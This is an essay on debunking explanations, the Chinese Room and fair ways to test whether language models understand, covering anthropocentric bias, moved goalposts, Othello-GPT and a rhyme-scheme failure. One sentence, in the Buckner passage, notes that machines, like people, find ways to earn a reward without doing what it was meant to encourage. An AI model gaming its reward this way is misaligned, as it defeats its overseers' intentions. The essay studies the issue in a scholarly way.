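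In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis described a common form of the fallacy, in which someone assumes that his opponent is wrong and then explains how he became so silly. Dennett avoided this by also arguing against Searle's premises. But a reader who thinks Dennett's remark about wishes alone refutes the Chinese Room argument commits the fallacy. So does anyone who dismisses the systems reply because Searle said its supporters were in the grip of an ideology.

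### When the source of a belief matters

Klement's cat example also shows why a belief's origin sometimes matters. If a person with good eyesight believes the cat is on the mat because she is looking at it from two metres away in daylight, her belief is probably true, since beliefs formed that way nearly always are. Wishful thinking is much less reliable, but Klement sees little reason to think it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces more false beliefs than true ones. Even a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Showing that a belief came from a wish can therefore remove a reason to accept it without giving a reason to think it false.

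A debunking explanation attributes a belief to causes that would produce it whether or not it were true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes how such an explanation can be used in an argument with two premises. The first is that some process explains why a person believes something, and the second is that this process doesn't track the truth. If both premises are true, her belief is unjustified. His example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would admire the opposite just as much.

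The first premise is hard to establish. If Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. That doesn't discredit his belief, because he also had good reasons for it. According to Kahane, the debunker has to show that the unreliable process excludes one that tracks the truth. A person may also begin with a wish and later find good reasons that would now keep her convinced even without the wish. The debunker then has to show that the wish made those reasons look better than they were.

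Debunking matters most when people have no more reasons to give and rely on intuition. If a mathematician hopes her theorem is true, other people can ignore her hopes and check the proof. But if she can say only that the theorem seems obvious to her, that impression is all the evidence she has offered, and how far others should trust it depends on where it came from.

### The Chinese Room, one step at a time

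A wish can't affect some steps in Searle's argument, but it might affect others. Searle stipulated that the man knows no Chinese, and anyone can check this by imagining asking him in English to point to the symbol for "hamburger". Even among people who would be delighted if machines understood language, nearly all agree that he couldn't do it.

We can also accept, whatever answer we wish for, that a complete description of a program need not mention what its symbols mean. The conclusion follows from the premises as long as "syntax" keeps the same meaning throughout, and a logician could confirm this without having any opinion about computers.

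The claim that nothing else in the room understands Chinese rests largely on how absurd it seems that a man, a rulebook and some paper could jointly understand anything. A debunking explanation can weaken that intuition. The whole system does answer correctly when someone asks it about hamburgers in Chinese, but Searle's supporters don't accept this as evidence of understanding.

People who picture far too small a system would probably find it mindless whether or not the real one understood Chinese, so a wish isn't needed to explain their judgment. This explanation is better supported than Dennett's, because anyone can work out how large the system would have to be, but nobody has measured what Searle's readers were hoping for.

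The premise that syntax is never enough for semantics has mixed support. People can accept it for written symbols in logic without being influenced by a wish, but they often extend it to running machines by appealing to the Chinese room. Kahane describes a similar problem in ethics, where a general principle can't rescue a discredited intuition if people accept the principle because of that intuition. So if a wish produced someone's verdict on the room, and she accepts the premise about syntax because of that verdict, both lose support. But if she accepts the premise because of a theory about how symbols come to refer to things, her wishes about machines give nobody a reason to ignore the theory.

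### What a wish does to the evidence

Imagine a reader who thinks it equally likely that the claim "nothing in the room understands Chinese" is true or false. She then learns that a thoughtful person has considered the claim and endorsed it. How far this should change her mind depends on how often such a person would endorse the claim if it were true, and how often if it were false. Call these rates $a$ and $b$. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true becomes

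$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{endorsed})=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose the person would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The probability rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2}=80\%$$

Now suppose the person wants the claim to be true, and the wish raises the rates to 90% and 70%. The same endorsement raises the probability only to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.7}\approx 56\%$$

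Nobody knows the real rates, but in this example the endorsement loses most of its value as evidence because the person would probably have endorsed the claim even if it were false. If the wish were so strong that the person was equally likely to endorse the claim whether it was true or false, the endorsement would be worthless as evidence and the reader should stay at 50%. She should go below 50% only if the person is *more* likely to endorse the claim when it is false, and a wish gives no reason to expect that.

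Discounting the biased endorsement doesn't weaken the reader's other evidence. If she were already 90% confident because of a theory of meaning, the endorsement would raise her confidence to about 92%.

A person's judgment is much more informative when it goes against his own wish. With the second pair of rates, he declines to endorse the claim 10% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false. If he declines, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to 25%. Roger Schank, whose story programs gave Searle his example, later denied that computers understand, which is notable for the same reason.

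Agreement among many people should be discounted for bias in the same way. Three independent endorsements at the unbiased rates would raise the probability from 50% to 98%, while three at the biased rates would raise it only to 68%. If the three people share a bias, even 68% is too high, because their endorsements are partly the same evidence. So the answers of the two thirds of philosophers who say the room doesn't understand are evidence only to the extent that they would have answered differently if it did.

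### People who want machines to understand

The same arithmetic applies when a shareholder in the company that built a model says that the model understands English. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 70% of the time when it was false, his word also raises the probability only from 50% to 56%. Kahane points out that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute. Here, the evidence that loneliness leads people to attribute minds to gadgets is, if anything, better than the evidence that human pride leads people to deny minds to machines.

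Researchers who hope to find human-like processing can also be too easily satisfied. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a 2023 article by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues about networks that recognise objects in pictures. Because these networks are about as accurate as people, many researchers suppose that they recognise objects in a similar way. Bowers and colleagues found the evidence for this remarkably weak and called for severe testing. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Such a test keeps the second rate in the arithmetic above low, whatever the tester hopes to find.

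Sceptics also use debunking explanations on the models themselves, saying, for instance, that a good answer shows no understanding because the model is only multiplying matrices or predicting the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, treat the Chinese Room as the classic argument of this type in computing. They say that such an explanation must compete with the explanation that the model understands, and must be the better of the two.

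Explaining a language model's output by matrix multiplication often doesn't rule out explaining it by understanding. We can explain why a woman opened her umbrella by describing her neurons, but she may still have opened it because she believed it was raining. Anyone who thinks the first kind of explanation rules out the second in machines has to say why it doesn't in people. Predicting the next token may not rule out reasoning either. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might have to do some logic.

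Grzankowski and colleagues are more willing to accept a debunking explanation when a model reports its own feelings, because its training text contains so many human reports of feelings. A lonely user who reads a chatbot's account of its own loneliness also has to allow for his wish to believe it.

Keeling and one of his co-authors work at Google, which sells language models. That is a reason to give less weight to their opinion that some talk of machine minds is reasonable. But people outside Google can check their point about the umbrella.

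### Fairer tests

Since nobody knows how strong the wishes are, it is better to design tests that limit their influence. The simplest precaution is to fix the criteria before seeing the result. A tester can publish which sense of "understand" she means, what score would count as success, and what she would conclude from a failure. This makes it harder to argue plausibly afterwards for whatever she wanted to believe, although she can still choose a bad criterion.

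She should also ask whether she would accept the same evidence from a human, an animal or an alien. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways of failing this check. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from people. They say a model that learns a general method of addition can be competent at addition even if its method isn't the one children learn at school, but a model that looks up memorised sums would not be. They add that if someone defines an ability partly by the material that carries it out, a machine will lack the ability by definition, and testing is pointless.

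People also tend to compare machines with an idealised human. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). Critics complain, for example, that AlphaGo played over 100 million games of Go against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that people learn from more examples than we commonly assume. He also argues that human decisions are often opaque, and that people, like machines, often find ways to earn a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

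When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although Noah built the Ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then says "that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues think both mistakes may come from matching a question too quickly with a familiar answer. Anyone who takes the riddle mistake as proof that models can't reason should be ready to draw the same conclusion about people from the Ark mistake.

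The check also exposes wishful arguments by enthusiasts. Hardly anyone would let a man practise medicine because he had passed an exam if he had memorised ten thousand old papers much like it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI systems, which can memorise far more than people and exploit shortcuts.

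Another precaution is to compare humans and models under matched conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which take account of the different limits on each side. Babies may drop their toys because they can't grip well, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float in mid-air, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. A fair test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

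Unequal conditions have distorted comparisons between people and language models. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at making subjects and verbs agree in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better. The form of the question can also matter. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on grammar when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers asked them which sentence was better. Many people who speak grammatically would also struggle to answer questions about grammar.

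Testers can stop graders from favouring humans or machines by hiding who produced each answer, as Turing did by having the judge communicate in writing. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so it helps to have them guess the source and to report how often they guess correctly. But a grader who saw only the conversation would pass Block's lookup machine, so somebody else has to examine how the system works.

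Opponents can also design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. It might have prevented a recent dispute about analogies. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models did as well as people, or better, on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. If the two sides had planned the test together, they could have decided first whether counting was part of the ability being tested and whether to let the models run code.

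### Moving the goalposts

People move the goalposts when they change what counts as success because they dislike the result. But changing a test after seeing the result can be reasonable. If a teacher discovers that her pupils saw the exam paper in advance, she can set a new one without being prejudiced against them.

A teacher can justify revising a test by showing that a pupil could pass the old one without knowing the subject. She should be willing to make the same change for any class, including one she likes, and the new test should still have a pass mark. Similarly, someone who says that winning a game requires understanding, then says that games never mattered after a machine wins, should explain how the machine could have won without understanding. He should also say whether he now doubts that human players understand, and what would convince him that a machine does.

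Writing new ARC puzzles passes this test, since developers had reportedly trained models on the public ones. But it is hard to say how new a puzzle has to be. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that familiarity also affects how well people do on cognitive tests. A sceptic who rejects every success because the training text might have contained something similar, without ever saying how different a task must be, has changed the standard to one that no model can meet.

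Enthusiasts can relax a test's standards after seeing the results. OpenAI's complaint about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness was reasonable, but it came after its own model had scored badly, and companies seldom object to tests that overstate their models' abilities. One safeguard is to rerun every model under the new conditions and publish both sets of scores.

Searle himself never moved the goalposts, because he said from the start that no behaviour would count.

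### The Othello board and the missing rhyme

The success of the Othello-GPT experiments holds up fairly well. Simple probes found the board in the model's internal states only after Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". A sceptic might call this moving the goalposts, since with enough relabelling, a person who badly wanted to find a board might find one anywhere. But the new labels led to a prediction that could have failed. If the model used the states the probes had found, changing one square in those states should change its moves to suit the altered board, and it did. A computer can check whether a move is legal, so the result doesn't depend on the graders' sympathies.

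Comparing models with animals is harder for both sceptics and enthusiasts. Neuroscientists say that rats have maps of their surroundings, partly because certain cells in a rat's brain fire when it is in particular places. Anyone who accepts this but denies that Othello-GPT represents a board has to point to a relevant difference. One possible difference is that a rat can use what it knows about a place for different purposes, such as finding food or escaping, whereas models trained on Othello made little use of the board in new tasks. But an enthusiast who accepts that standard can't say the model understands Othello as a player does. A fair comparison with a human would also require someone who had seen only lists of random legal moves, and she might never realise they came from a board game.

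GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then failed to complete a poem that used it, and this failure needs the same scrutiny. The researchers tested no people, and a student who made one such mistake would probably get another chance. GPT-4o also wrote its answer without a draft, whereas a poet can try several words before choosing one. But GPT-4o agreed afterwards that its line didn't rhyme, so it could apparently tell which words rhymed. This counts against blaming the failure on tokens, the chunks of text that models receive, which have led models to miscount the r's in "strawberry".

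A better test would let both people and models write drafts, then have graders judge the mixed poems without knowing who wrote them. The two sides would agree beforehand how many failures would count against understanding. If the models' mistakes disappeared once they could revise, the original failure would be like a baby dropping a toy. If the models still made far more mistakes than people who could define the scheme equally well, their case would be closer to Nim's. The same study's mixed results for o3-mini, which could reason before answering, suggest that the test wouldn't fully support either side.
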